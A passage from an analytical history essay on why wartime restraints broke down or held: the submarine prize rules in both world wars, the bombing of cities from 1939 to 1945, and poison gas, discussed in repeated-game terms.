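Holtzendorff saw this risk and accepted it. He wrote that war with the United States was so serious that Germany should do everything to avoid it except give up the weapon he expected to bring victory. He expected that the Americans would lack the ships to send many troops and would not fight on alone once Britain had made peace. He also believed that Germany faced exhaustion unless it won before August 1917. In repeated-game terms, he gave little weight to the future because he expected the war to end before the penalty could take effect. On 8 January 1917, Field Marshal Hindenburg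 said that the army fully expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse". The next day the Kaiser and his advisers decided to begin the submarine campaign on 1 February.

The forecast of sinkings was accurate. According to historian Holger Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, the U-boats sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 tons in each of the next two. British leaders were badly frightened. In April Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that he could see no solution.

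But Britain did not ask for peace. Holtzendorff had treated its economy as fragile, and Herwig describes how it adapted. Bakers mixed other grains into wheat flour, which saved about thirteen weeks' supply, and farmers ploughed up grassland. Four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed, so the government only had to give grain priority over other cargoes. Holtzendorff had also dismissed convoys as easy targets, but only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost.

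The United States declared war on 6 April 1917. By the summer of 1918 its soldiers were reaching France at a rate of 10,000 a day, and the submarines did not torpedo any troop transports on the way to France. Almost half of the 962,000 men the US Navy escorted travelled in eighteen German liners that the American government had seized in its ports. Holtzendorff had counted on the Germans wrecking most of their ships in those ports. The U-boat service lost 199 boats at sea and 5,249 men, about half its strength.

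It is unclear whether Germany would have done better to keep the pledge. The restricted campaign was sinking 400,000 tons a month, two thirds of what Holtzendorff promised from the unrestricted one, without bringing America into the war. After the war, the official German naval history criticised the Admiralty for making too little of submarine warfare under prize rules. But the restricted campaign would probably have sunk less as more British ships carried guns and joined convoys. The case for keeping the pledge also relies on hindsight, since even Jellicoe doubted at the time that Britain would hold out.

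### The rule of 1936

Governments wrote the prize rules for submarines into a naval treaty in 1930, and a protocol signed in London on 6 November 1936 repeated them word for word, with no expiry date. Poland joined the next year, and its official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, printed the text in English under the title *Protokół dotyczący przepisów o akcji wojennej łodzi podwodnych*. Submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A warship may not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in "a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is fit and land or another ship is close enough to make the people in them safe.

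Germany accepted the protocol on 23 November 1936, seventeen days after the signing. Japan and the United States were among the original signatories.

The protocol contains no exception for a submarine in danger. The Nuremberg judges therefore concluded that a commander who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship pass (the French history site PHDN reproduces this passage of the judgment). On that strict reading, the rule protected nearly every merchant ship in mid-ocean that stopped when told to. The American officers at the trial thought the rule made effective submarine warfare against trade impossible.

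The rule also restricted only the attacker. A merchant captain could carry guns and report submarines without losing the rule's protection, at least until he resisted. But the Naval Institute's article criticized the text for allowing a submarine to torpedo a ship merely for trying to escape, when older law had allowed a warship only to force it to stop. So the rule required more than a submarine could usually do, yet it also gave the submarine's captain a legal excuse to attack whenever a frightened crew fled.

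### How the rule collapsed again

The U-boats began the Second World War under orders from Hitler to respect the rules, and Dönitz repeated those orders to his captains by wire on 3 September 1939. That evening Fritz-Julius Lemp, commanding U-30, sank the liner Athenia 250 miles northwest of Ireland. Legro puts the dead at 112, while 1,088 people got into the lifeboats.

Lemp said he had mistaken the Athenia for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro says the ship was neither zigzagging nor unlit, and that on that clear evening U-30 came close enough for its crew to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. He thinks the sinking was a mistake and traces it to the U-boat service's aggressive training. Hitler and the head of his navy at first refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible. Once they knew, the navy altered U-30's log to conceal the sinking.

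Britain believed the sinking was deliberate and began countermeasures. German submarine officers then cited those countermeasures to argue for fewer restrictions. Most of the dates in the table come from the American officers' report. The announcement about ramming comes from the Nuremberg judgment, in another extract from PHDN, and the British order of May 1940 comes from the passage already mentioned.

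| Date | German steps | British steps |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1939 | U-boats may attack at once any ship that uses its radio when summoned | The government announces that all merchant ships will soon carry guns |
| 27 September | | The Admiralty plans to put depth charges on the faster merchant ships |
| 1 October | | The Admiralty announces that it has told merchant ships to ram U-boats if possible |
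| 29 October | U-boats may attack passenger ships under escort | |
| 17 November | U-boats may attack armed passenger liners | |
| 24 November | Germany warns neutral ships to stay out of a "danger zone" | |
| January 1940 | U-boats are to treat Greek ships in the zone as enemies | |
| February 1940 | Neutral ships bound for an enemy port lose their neutral rights | |
| 8 May 1940 | | The Admiralty announces an order to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak at night |

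Dönitz told the court that every German step answered a British breach. The American officers replied that whether a step counts as retaliation depends on its timing, which was unclear here. Both governments acted on 24 September. Two days earlier, a German staff memorandum had proposed sinking darkened ships without warning and recording the victims in the log as enemy cruisers. Dönitz dismissed it as the idea of a young staff officer and said the navy never adopted it. The American officers thought Germany was eager to drop the rule and wanted to look like the injured party.

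Sources also disagree about the date of War Order 154, in which Dönitz told his captains not to rescue survivors. Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021), which describes the day the British prosecutor read the order out, dates it to December 1939, while the American officers place it in early 1940. Dönitz told captains to ignore lifeboats, whatever the weather or the distance from land, and added, "We must be harsh in this war". He maintained that the order was meant to stop inexperienced captains from risking their boats out of sympathy for shipwrecked sailors. This is the argument that obeying the rule endangered the submarine, but by then Germany had abandoned most of the rule, and the order removed one of the last parts a captain might still have chosen to follow.

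### Why retaliation in kind did not deter Germany

British submarines faced the same danger as German ones, so the danger does not explain why Germany gave up the rule so much sooner than Britain. On 12 December 1939 the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen at 2,000 yards. The captain could have torpedoed it from under water, but he surfaced and ordered it to stop, and a German aircraft then drove the submarine off. He wrote in his report that he had no special instructions about the Bremen and considered himself bound by international law. According to Legro, the liner was serving as a troopship, so he could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

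This is good evidence that a commander might accept danger to keep the rule. But Britain lost little overall by keeping it, because British surface ships had already driven much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas, leaving few targets for submarines. For the same reason, Britain could not strongly threaten to retaliate in kind. Germany could feed and supply itself largely over land, while Britain lived on imports by sea. If both sides sank merchant ships without warning, Britain would suffer far more. Germany would lose almost nothing by moving from joint restraint to joint violation, so its R − P in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

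Britain could hurt Germany badly with its blockade. Herwig reports that the German health office blamed the blockade for 730,000 deaths in the First World War. But once the blockade was in force, it was of little use as a threat. Britain could have offered to relax it if the U-boats showed restraint, but that would have meant giving up its best weapon to protect a rule that Germany had already promised to obey.

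Britain turned to unrestricted attacks soon after Germany's invasion of Norway in April 1940 gave British submarines new targets. German troops and supplies had to cross the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and the British order of 8 May applied to those waters. Some versions of the order have "on sight" rather than "at night", but under either wording, British submarines no longer had to stop and search ships there. Germany had been breaking the rule for months, so Britain could call this reciprocity. The timing suggests that the new targets mattered at least as much, because Britain had not responded to German violations this way the previous autumn.

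### What neutrals could still prevent

Only neutral governments were likely to punish Germany for breaking the rule, and the order in which it abandoned restraint reflects this. British cargo ships, which no neutral would go to war to protect, lost most of their protection within weeks. Passenger liners, which might have Americans aboard, kept theirs longer, even though they could carry troops and a British army was crossing to France at the time. Neutral ships were the last to lose protection.

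An undated order to U-boat captains, reproduced by the U-boat Archive, exempted unescorted passenger ships while allowing attacks on other British merchant ships. Captains were to treat a ship as a passenger ship if it appeared to be built for more than 120 passengers, which they could judge by counting its lifeboats and promenade decks. The order was typed in soluble ink, presumably so that it would not survive if the submarine sank.

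Germany also hid its violations from neutrals. In the Bristol Channel, and later along a wider stretch of coast, captains could torpedo neutral ships without warning, but only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake. They then falsified their logs so that Germany could blame mines. In a closing speech at Nuremberg (Harvard Law School, 1946), Dönitz's lawyer explained that openly declaring such zones would have caused political tension with the neutrals and possibly armed conflict. Germany was trying to lower q, the chance that a violation is noticed and punished, and here the punishment would have come from countries outside the war.

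The United States had meanwhile made the penalty less likely by barring its own merchant ships from the waters around Britain. This reduced incidents that might draw the country into the war, but it also left the U-boats with fewer American ships to avoid. In November, Germany declared its danger zone over the waters that the Americans had already closed to their own ships.

Fear of how neutrals would react thus delayed the rule's collapse and determined which ships lost their protection first, but it did not save the rule in either war. In 1917 Germany accepted the penalty because it expected to win before it mattered. In 1939 and 1940 Germany avoided the penalty by abandoning the rule in steps, taking each one only when the risk looked bearable.

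### The American order of 1941

The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over the sinking of merchant ships without warning, and it had helped write the rule of 1930. It gave up the rule on its first day of war with Japan. After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the navy ordered its forces that day to "execute unrestricted submarine warfare", as quoted by the Naval Submarine League. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, confirmed in written answers to the Nuremberg tribunal that the United States had fought this way from the start.

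The order came too early to be a response to anything American submarines had suffered while obeying the rule against Japan. It was also not a response to Japanese attacks on merchant ships in particular, since the attack on Pearl Harbor mainly targeted warships and airfields. American planners could, however, learn from two years of war in the Atlantic, where armed merchant ships and aircraft had made surfacing more dangerous. Both sides there had stopped observing the rule, so the planners may have considered it already abandoned.

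The United States also faced a far greater temptation to break the rule than Britain ever had. Japan was an island country that depended on imports, and American submarines, together with mines, eventually reduced its merchant fleet to less than a quarter of its original tonnage. Japan could attack American merchant ships in return, but the United States did not need imports by sea to survive. No remaining neutral power could respond by joining the war against the United States, as the United States had done against Germany in 1917.

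## Bombing of cities, where the line was unclear

Bomber crews in 1939 had no agreed rule like the prize rules, which submarine captains understood even when they could not obey them safely. The crews' governments had promised to spare civilians, but had never settled which buildings in an industrial city counted as military, or how many civilian deaths in an attack on those buildings would break the promise.

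### Draft rules that no state ratified

The most serious attempt to settle these questions was the Hague Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), whose second part deals with air warfare. Article 22 forbids bombing to terrorise civilians, damage private property without military character or injure non-combatants. Article 24 permits bombing only against a military objective, meaning something whose destruction would give the attacker an obvious military advantage. The objectives that qualify are military forces, works and depots, "important and well-known" arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes.

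The draft's rules on bombing cities depend heavily on distance from the front. Near the land fighting, aircraft may bomb a city if it is reasonable to presume that the military concentration there is important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Elsewhere, they may not bomb cities as such. They must not attack even a genuine military objective if they cannot hit it without bombing the population indiscriminately.

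Almost every term in Article 24 could be read broadly. A railway that carries commuters in the morning and troops at night serves military purposes. The article gives no distance for the "immediate vicinity" of the fighting, and an armoured column could advance close enough to a city within days to put it in that area. The phrase "military objective" came from the British. The American draft listed what aircraft could and could not bomb, and the American delegation complained that the British phrase left too much to the individual commander's judgment.

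The duty to abstain was the strictest part of the draft. It made the lawfulness of a raid depend on the attacker's accuracy, so an air force that could hit nothing smaller than a town would have had almost no lawful targets behind the front. Like the prize rules, it most restricted the side whose weapons were least suited to complying with it.

Governments never accepted that burden. In April 1930 a British minister told the Commons that Britain had taken no steps to ratify the draft because the powers concerned could not all agree on it (Hansard, 1930). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) still treated the rules as the best available guide to a future convention, but governments never concluded one.

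An older rule of land warfare protected undefended towns. The rule made sense for armies, which had no reason to shell a town they could enter without a fight. A bomber cannot occupy a town, and a city hundreds of miles from the front might have anti-aircraft guns, which arguably made it defended.

British leaders knew about these difficulties. *Debating bombing and foreign intervention*, a post on the history blog Airminded, quotes Neville Chamberlain saying before the war that trying to win by bombing civilians was "absolutely contrary to international law". He also asked whether a church becomes a military objective when a division uses it as its headquarters.

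### Roosevelt's appeal and the replies

On 1 September 1939, Roosevelt (1939) sent the same message to Britain, France, Italy, Germany and Poland, asking each government to declare that it would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air. But each government's promise would depend on all its opponents observing the same rules.

The American ambassador in Paris, Bullitt (1939), received the French reply that evening. Hitler's answer, which Hansard's *War and Civilians* prints in full, endorsed the request "unconditionally" but two sentences later made enemy compliance a "self-evident prerequisite". He had been blunter in the Reichstag the same day, warning that an enemy who fought by other methods would receive an answer that would "deprive him of hearing and sight" (quoted in The Spectator's *News of the Week*, 1939).

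The governments seemed to be agreeing to one limit, but their wording differed.

| Text | What it ruled out | What would release a government from it |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's appeal, 1 September | Bombing civilian populations or unfortified cities | Opponents not observing the same rules |
| French reply, 1 September | Bombing anything but "strictly military objectives" | A breach of the limits on air forces |
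| Anglo-French declaration, 3 September | Bombing anything but strictly military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word" | A breach of any limit, including those on submarines and gas |
| Hitler's reply | Bombing non-military objectives | Opposing air forces not keeping to the same rule |

A raid could comply with one of these texts and violate another. Roosevelt's wording protected unfortified cities but left unclear whether a barracks inside one could be bombed. The Anglo-French wording allowed bombing the barracks but not the houses around it, even in a fortified city. None of the texts covered cases where a crew could not hit the barracks without hitting the houses. In the Lords debate of 13 September, according to Hansard, Strabolgi could think of only one military target in Germany, the fortified island of Heligoland, that was far enough from civilians to avoid this problem.

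### Poland: a breach that Britain let pass

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the war, as a minister later told the Commons in Hansard (1943). He called Warsaw an unfortified town and dated Hitler's reply to Roosevelt to 3 September. But the reply mentions the Reichstag speech "of to-day", so Hitler made his promise on the same day that his air force was bombing Warsaw. In New Zealand, the Gisborne Herald's *Attitude to Roosevelt* (1939) printed the reply beside a Polish government statement that civilian losses already made German compliance doubtful.

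German troops reached the outskirts of Warsaw about a week later, and the Polish army held the city until late September. Under the Hague draft, Warsaw would thus have counted first as a city behind the lines and then, within one short campaign, as a city at the front. This gave Germany an argument for the later raids but not the first ones. Even at the front, the draft required an attacker to weigh the danger to civilians.

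The British government changed its reading of the evidence during September 1939. On 6 September R. A. Butler, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that the information was inconclusive but tended to show that the Germans were generally attacking objectives of military use, although many civilians had died (Hansard, 1939). A German announcement about bombing open towns followed a week later, and The Spectator took it as Hitler's real answer to Roosevelt. By 20 September, another minister said, the government had no reasonable doubt that the announcement was authentic (Hansard, 1939).

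On 27 September Butler spoke of "ample evidence" of indiscriminate bombing. The British ambassador to Poland had reported a deliberate attack on Krzemieniec, which then housed the Polish foreign ministry and foreign diplomats. Butler believed the town contained no military objective. Under its own declaration, Britain was now free to respond, but it continued to drop leaflets.

In the same exchange (Hansard, 1939), Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal member, proposed that a neutral commission go to the scene of any alleged bombing of civilians and report whether it was deliberate. Neither side would take reprisals before the report, or at all if the deaths were accidental. In terms of the repeated game, this was an attempt to reduce e, the chance that a mistake ends mutual restraint, without letting deliberate violators go unpunished. Butler said that earlier experience of such commissions made the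 difficulties "almost insuperable". Inspectors could have counted craters and bodies, but to prove intent they would have needed the orders in the attacker's files.

### May 1940: who began, and who replied

Britain bombed Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, three days before Germany bombed Rotterdam, so Rotterdam cannot have provoked the British raid. Bomber Command may have acted on its own authority.

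Dutch troops at Rotterdam were blocking the German advance, and German commanders called in bombers to break their resistance. The two sides were already discussing the city's surrender when the aircraft arrived on 14 May 1940. Some of the crews turned back, but the rest dropped their bombs, and the fires destroyed the city centre. The Germans regarded the raid as support for an army attacking a defended city. Much of the outside world saw it as a terror raid that seemed to have worked, because the Dutch surrendered within hours.

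The British Cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine the day after the bombing of Rotterdam, but its agenda suggests that ministers were responding to the situation in France. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, describes air policy as the second of fifteen items, prompted largely by grave warnings from the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud. Ministers refused to send France more fighters and discussed whether to bomb military objectives in the Ruhr and elsewhere in Germany. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* likewise attributes the decision to Britain's worsening military position, and adds that the idea of such a campaign was much older. Rotterdam may have made the decision easier to defend in public.

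*The beginning of Bomber Command's Strategic Air Offensive against Germany* (Tales, Anecdotes and Trivia, 2020) reports that 99 bombers took off that night. Formally, Britain was still keeping its promise, because the Cabinet had approved only military objectives. But the Ruhr was a crowded industrial region far from the fighting, and the crews were looking for their targets in the dark.

Germany did not retaliate, though its leaders knew about the raids from reports by the SS security service. Legro notes that German bombers attacked strategic targets on only four days of the western campaign, all in June, when they struck aircraft factories in Paris and fuel dumps at Marseille. Hitler's directive of 24 May had authorised the air force to wage war against Britain itself, so a lack of permission does not explain the restraint. Legro accepts that Hitler's hope for peace with Britain partly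 explains it. But when that hope faded in July, the air force still had orders to defeat the RAF and help an invasion, and to use terror bombing only in retaliation.

Britain thus bombed Germany for three months without retaliation in kind. A government looking for harmful consequences of escalation would have seen very few, though ministers may not have reasoned that way.

### London, Berlin and Churchill's motive

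In August 1940, neither side was bombing the other's capital, the one clear line that remained. On the night of the 24th, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and bombed London. They had been sent to attack aircraft factories and oil refineries at Rochester and Thameshaven, some twenty miles east of the city. Legro reports light damage and four deaths. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and he was so angry that the crews were transferred to the infantry.

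Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. Historians have offered three explanations.

The British official historians, Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, emphasise Churchill's anger. He wanted the Germans to "get as good as they were giving". On this reading, he may have thought the raid was a deliberate attack. Legro doubts this, because twelve aircraft doing minor damage hardly looked like the start of a campaign against the capital, and Churchill had earlier played down the German raids, noting how few people any one of them affected. Little weight should be given to the claim that Britain knew from intercepted messages of Hitler's ban on bombing London, because it rests on a single uncorroborated interview by David Irving, whom an English court later found to have falsified historical evidence.

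George Quester, an American political scientist, suggested in 1966 that Churchill meant to provoke Hitler into bombing London, and so to draw the German air force away from the RAF's fighter defences. The Germans did shift their attacks to London in September, and the fighters gained time to recover. But there is little direct evidence that Churchill planned it. Frederick Sallagar objected in 1969 that Fighter Command was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August and reached its worst point about two weeks later. Churchill would also have needed to be confident that Hitler would retaliate, and Hitler had ignored British raids since May.

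The third possibility is that Churchill already wanted to escalate and used the accident as his justification. On 8 July he had written that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down. On 20 July he asked about bombing Berlin and gave 1 September as a planning date, partly to wait for longer nights and the new Stirling bomber. Legro takes the fixed date as a sign that the raid did not depend on what Germany did. But in the same exchange Churchill wanted to be able to answer an attack on London, and a government that relies on the threat of retaliation has to prepare it in advance, so the date may have been part of that preparation. The July papers show that he was ready and fairly eager to bomb Berlin, but not that he would have done so if London had stayed untouched.

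These motives could easily have coexisted. The temptation to bomb cities had also grown since the spring, because after the fall of France Britain had few other ways to strike at Germany. A lack of information does not easily explain how the two governments interpreted events. Hitler reportedly treated British raids in May as a lapse, although at least those after the 15th were policy. Churchill treated a German mistake in August as an attack that required an answer. Both leaders interpreted ambiguous evidence to suit the war they wanted to fight, and Legro traces the difference between them to the beliefs of their air forces.

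Germany began its sustained bombing of London on 7 September. Airminded's *Reprisals after notice* describes a plan that Victor Cazalet, a Conservative member of Parliament, proposed in a letter to The Times soon afterwards. He wanted Britain to name about twelve German towns and announce that it would wipe out one every night until Germany stopped its indiscriminate bombing. The threat had merits, since the Germans would know exactly what would bring the punishment and what would end it, but Bomber Command could not have carried it out.

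### How poor aim became policy

In the first month of the war, the RAF lost so many aircraft raiding German warships in the North Sea that Britain decided to make most of its strategic attacks at night, according to the Italian Ministry of Defence. Darkness protected the bombers but hid their targets, which shifted risk from the aircrews to civilians. Submarines had the same effect when they stayed under water.

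For nearly two years the government relied largely on what crews reported. In 1941 Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a young economist named David Bensusan-Butt check those reports against photographs. According to Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), a blog on the campaign, Butt examined 650 pictures from 100 raids in June and July and finished by 18 August. He counted an aircraft as having reached its target if it came within five miles, a circle of nearly eighty square miles. Among crews who claimed to have attacked, the shares that did so were:

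| Conditions | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

Among all bombers that set out, the share was about one in five. Churchill called it "an awful thought" that three quarters of the bombs might be going astray. Charles Portal, by then head of the RAF, objected that the weather had been poor and that Butt had covered only a tenth of the command's sorties. These were fair objections to the exact figures, but post-war research also found poor accuracy, with 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 landing in open country.

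Such poor aim also made it almost impossible for the victim to judge intent. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has begun to attack homes deliberately, and then finds bombs on a residential district. Deliberate attacks on homes hit them nine times in ten. If raids on factories hit homes only one time in twenty, the chance that this raid was deliberate rises to 67 per cent. If they hit homes three times in four, it rises only to about 12 per cent.

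After Butt's findings, Britain worked on better navigation, but it also chose a target large enough to hit. The Hague draft would have required it to suspend attacks on German cities until its navigation improved. On 14 February 1942, a new directive ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the enemy's civilian population, and of industrial workers in particular. The next day, Portal clarified that crews should aim at built-up areas and not, for instance, at dockyards or aircraft factories. No treaty on air warfare expressly prohibited this practice, known as area bombing, until 1977.

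The directive had causes besides inaccurate bombing. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* places the turn towards morale before the Butt Report, at a time when nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would help win the war. British morale had, if anything, seemed to rise under bombing. The chiefs of staff had already included "psychological targets" among the means of defeating Germany on 25 May 1940. Butt's figures discredited the main alternative to a policy that already had supporters. Those supporters also had a serious military argument. Britain had no army on the western European mainland, so stopping the bombers would have relieved Germany of the only heavy pressure from that direction.

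Better equipment slowly reduced bombing errors. Gee, a radio navigation system, could locate an aircraft only to within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long and half a mile wide, according to the official history of Canada's wartime air force. In April 1942, sixty-nine aircraft bombed Cologne using only Gee, and some of the bombs fell ten miles away.

At Hamburg in July 1943, bombers acting on the directive found their target, a port that was easy to recognise on the aircraft's radar. On the night of the 27th the separate fires joined into a firestorm. The raids killed tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians. Bombing elsewhere remained inaccurate. In one raid on Berlin, only five of 468 bombing photographs showed a position within three miles of the aiming point, yet the Government of Canada's history records the destruction of thirteen industrial works and 2,115 houses.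 A raid this inaccurate would have failed completely against a factory, but against a city it counted as doing considerable damage, so the change of target also reduced the pressure to aim better.

The official description of the targets changed far less than the targets did. In September 1939 Chamberlain promised never to attack civilians "for purposes of mere terrorism", which did not rule out attacking them for some other purpose. In January 1944 the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, said that the bombing aimed to paralyse German war industry and transport, both of which are on the Hague draft's list of lawful objectives. George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, quoted Sinclair in the Lords on 9 February (Hansard, 1944). Bell accepted that attacks on war industry would kill civilians, but he insisted on a fair balance between means and ends and asked whether ministers understood what area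 bombing was destroying.

Mottistone expected in 1939 that an air force would move gradually from bombing small towns to bombing large ones. In practice, governments widened the definition of the target from a factory to the district around it, and then to the workers who lived there. Each step was small enough that a government could present it as applying the previous rule, and none gave the enemy an obvious new limit to enforce.

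### The fire raids on Japan

The United States repeated much of this in a few months. Its air force believed in daylight attacks on selected industrial targets, and from November 1944 its B-29 bombers tried to destroy Japanese aircraft factories from high altitude, but cloud and very strong winds made the bombing inaccurate. Curtis LeMay took command of the force in January 1945. On the night of 9 March he sent it over Tokyo at low altitude with incendiaries, which burned out a large part of the city and killed tens of thousands of people. Fire raids on dozens of other Japanese cities followed.

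American commanders argued that the district was a military target because small workshops among its wooden houses were making parts for the war industry. This was partly true, but the same argument could justify burning almost any Japanese city. Planners in Washington had studied incendiary attacks for years and had been pressing for them, but LeMay himself decided that the bombers would fly low that night.

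The threat of retaliation could hardly have restrained him. Japan had bombed Chinese cities since the 1930s and had no practical means of bombing American ones on a comparable scale. The United States had also just spent two years fighting beside Britain, which treated built-up areas as targets, so the fire raids crossed no line that the Allies were still observing.

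## Poison gas, where the restraint mostly held

The United States burned Japanese cities in 1945 but did not use poison gas on them or on Japanese troops, though its army chief of staff wanted to gas the troops. An earlier ban on gas had collapsed within nine months of the start of the First World War.

### The ban that failed in 1915

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Mattox points out in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that the declaration bound its parties only in wars with each other, and that it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

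Both sides edged towards breaking the restraint on gas. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I*, the French tried tear gas in the opening weeks of the war, in amounts so small that the Germans never noticed. In January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 shells of tear gas at the Russians, but most of the gas froze. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, the Germans opened 5,000 cylinders and let 168 tons of chlorine drift into the French trenches. The French line broke along more than four miles. German infantry refused to follow the cloud, and Canadian troops closed the gap.

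The Hague ban covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany argued that it had broken no rule by releasing gas from cylinders. The argument was weak, because the Hague conferences had separately banned poison and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

The Allies were using chlorine by September. A British corps commander, Sir Charles Ferguson, called gas a cowardly form of warfare but said in the same statement that Britain must not refuse to copy it. Stronger agents followed. *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1989) reports that Britain suffered about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and over 160,000 in the 16 months after. Mustard gas burns the skin through clothing, so a mask alone no longer protected a soldier.

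However, neither side dropped gas on the other's cities. *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* (Michaels, 2024) attributes this to fear of retaliation and fear of turning neutral opinion against whoever did it first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that bombs would have scattered the gas too thinly to do much. Schelling's claim that "some gas" offers no obvious stopping place therefore needs qualifying, since armies already using gas on each other did stop short of bombing cities with it. That limit may have lasted partly because there was little to gain by crossing it.

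### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

The victors tried again to ban gas in the Washington negotiations of 1921–22. All five participants had to approve the treaty, and it failed because France objected to its article on submarines. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only gas and bacteriological weapons. It banned the use of all poisonous gases in war, so states could no longer argue over whether the gas came from cylinders or projectiles.

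The Protocol left states free to make and store gas, and it provided for neither inspection nor sanctions. According to Weekly, some thirty states also attached reservations that allowed them to use gas in retaliation. The British and French reservations, which were of a common type, limited the promise to wars against other parties to the Protocol and ended it towards any enemy that used gas or whose allies did. The remaining promise not to use gas first therefore depended on the conduct of whole coalitions.

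Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Protocol when they went to war with each other in 1941, and the American Senate did not approve it until the 1970s. Their restraint on using gas against each other held even though no treaty required it, which suggests that ratification was not essential.

### Victims who could not reply

Italy broke the Protocol within a few months of invading Ethiopia in 1935. Its aircraft first dropped mustard gas in bombs, then flew in groups of nine to fifteen and sprayed it over soldiers, civilians, cattle, rivers and pastures. Many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot and had no protective clothing. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, asked what guarantee there could be that a power which used gas in Africa would not use it in Europe.

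Japan began making gas in secret in 1929, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, and used it extensively in China. By 1939 the Chinese government had counted 886 attacks. It protested to the League of Nations but received no help.

Japan's orders on the use of gas changed with the enemy its troops faced. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post, says that Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander in southern China use gas. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into the southern part of French Indochina, the army chief of staff expressly forbade it. The post presumes that the high command worried that Western powers could retaliate in kind. It cites no document that gives this reason, but the army had the same weapon in both places, and the most obvious difference was who might retaliate.

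Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, most of them Jews. This was genocide against captives, not a method of fighting, so the Protocol's rules for war between states hardly applied to it. But the murders make it hard to believe that Hitler spared Allied soldiers because he found gas abhorrent. Some Americans urged Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped. American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, answered that the matter was outside their responsibilities.

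### The means to retaliate

The main powers could all answer a gas attack with gas, though not equally well. Over the war the United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany 70,000, Britain 40,000 and Japan 7,500. Weekly puts German production at up to 12,000 tons a month by mid-1943. At that rate Germany would have produced its total for the war in six months, so his figure is probably for capacity rather than output.

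Britain started the war with only a small quantity of mustard gas and had enough for effective retaliation by December 1941. So for the first two years, Germany had less to fear from British gas than the later stockpiles suggest. But Germany may not have known this, and a government deciding whether to use gas had to consider the enemy's current and future stocks.

Cities were the most exposed targets. In May 1942 Churchill announced that Britain would treat an unprovoked gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself, and would respond by carrying gas warfare "far and wide against military objectives in Germany". Most British bombers then could not hit anything smaller than a town.

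The promise alarmed the British chiefs of staff. Legro reports that they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, so a false report from the eastern front could have started a gas war that reached London. Extending the threat to protect an ally gave Germany more reason not to use gas, but it also added another way for the restraint to fail by mistake.

American leaders disagreed about whether to threaten at all. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the United States to declare that it would observe the ban. Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected that this would look weak and start a public argument that might slow gas production. He believed that only fear of retaliation restrained the enemy, and that the best policy was "to keep our mouths tight shut".

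In June 1942 Roosevelt nevertheless warned Japan that if it continued to use gas against China or any other ally, the United States would retaliate in kind. A year later he also committed his own government to restraint, promising that it would "under no circumstances" use such weapons unless its enemies used them first.

Germany also held back its most dangerous chemical weapons. A German chemist working on insecticides had discovered the military value of tabun, a nerve agent, in 1936, and sarin followed in 1938. The Allies had nothing comparable. But Otto Ambros, a chemist who advised Hitler, gave him an exaggerated account of what an Allied counterattack would do, according to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017). Ambros reportedly assumed that the Allies had nerve agents too, because much of the underlying chemistry had been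 published. If Hitler believed him, he feared retaliation with nerve agents that the Allies did not have.

By keeping its nerve agents secret, Germany gave up a threat that could have deterred Britain from using gas. The Allies learned of the agents only when they overran stocks of them in April 1945. Until then, any British estimate of the harm a gas war would do was too low.

### What gas was worth to an army

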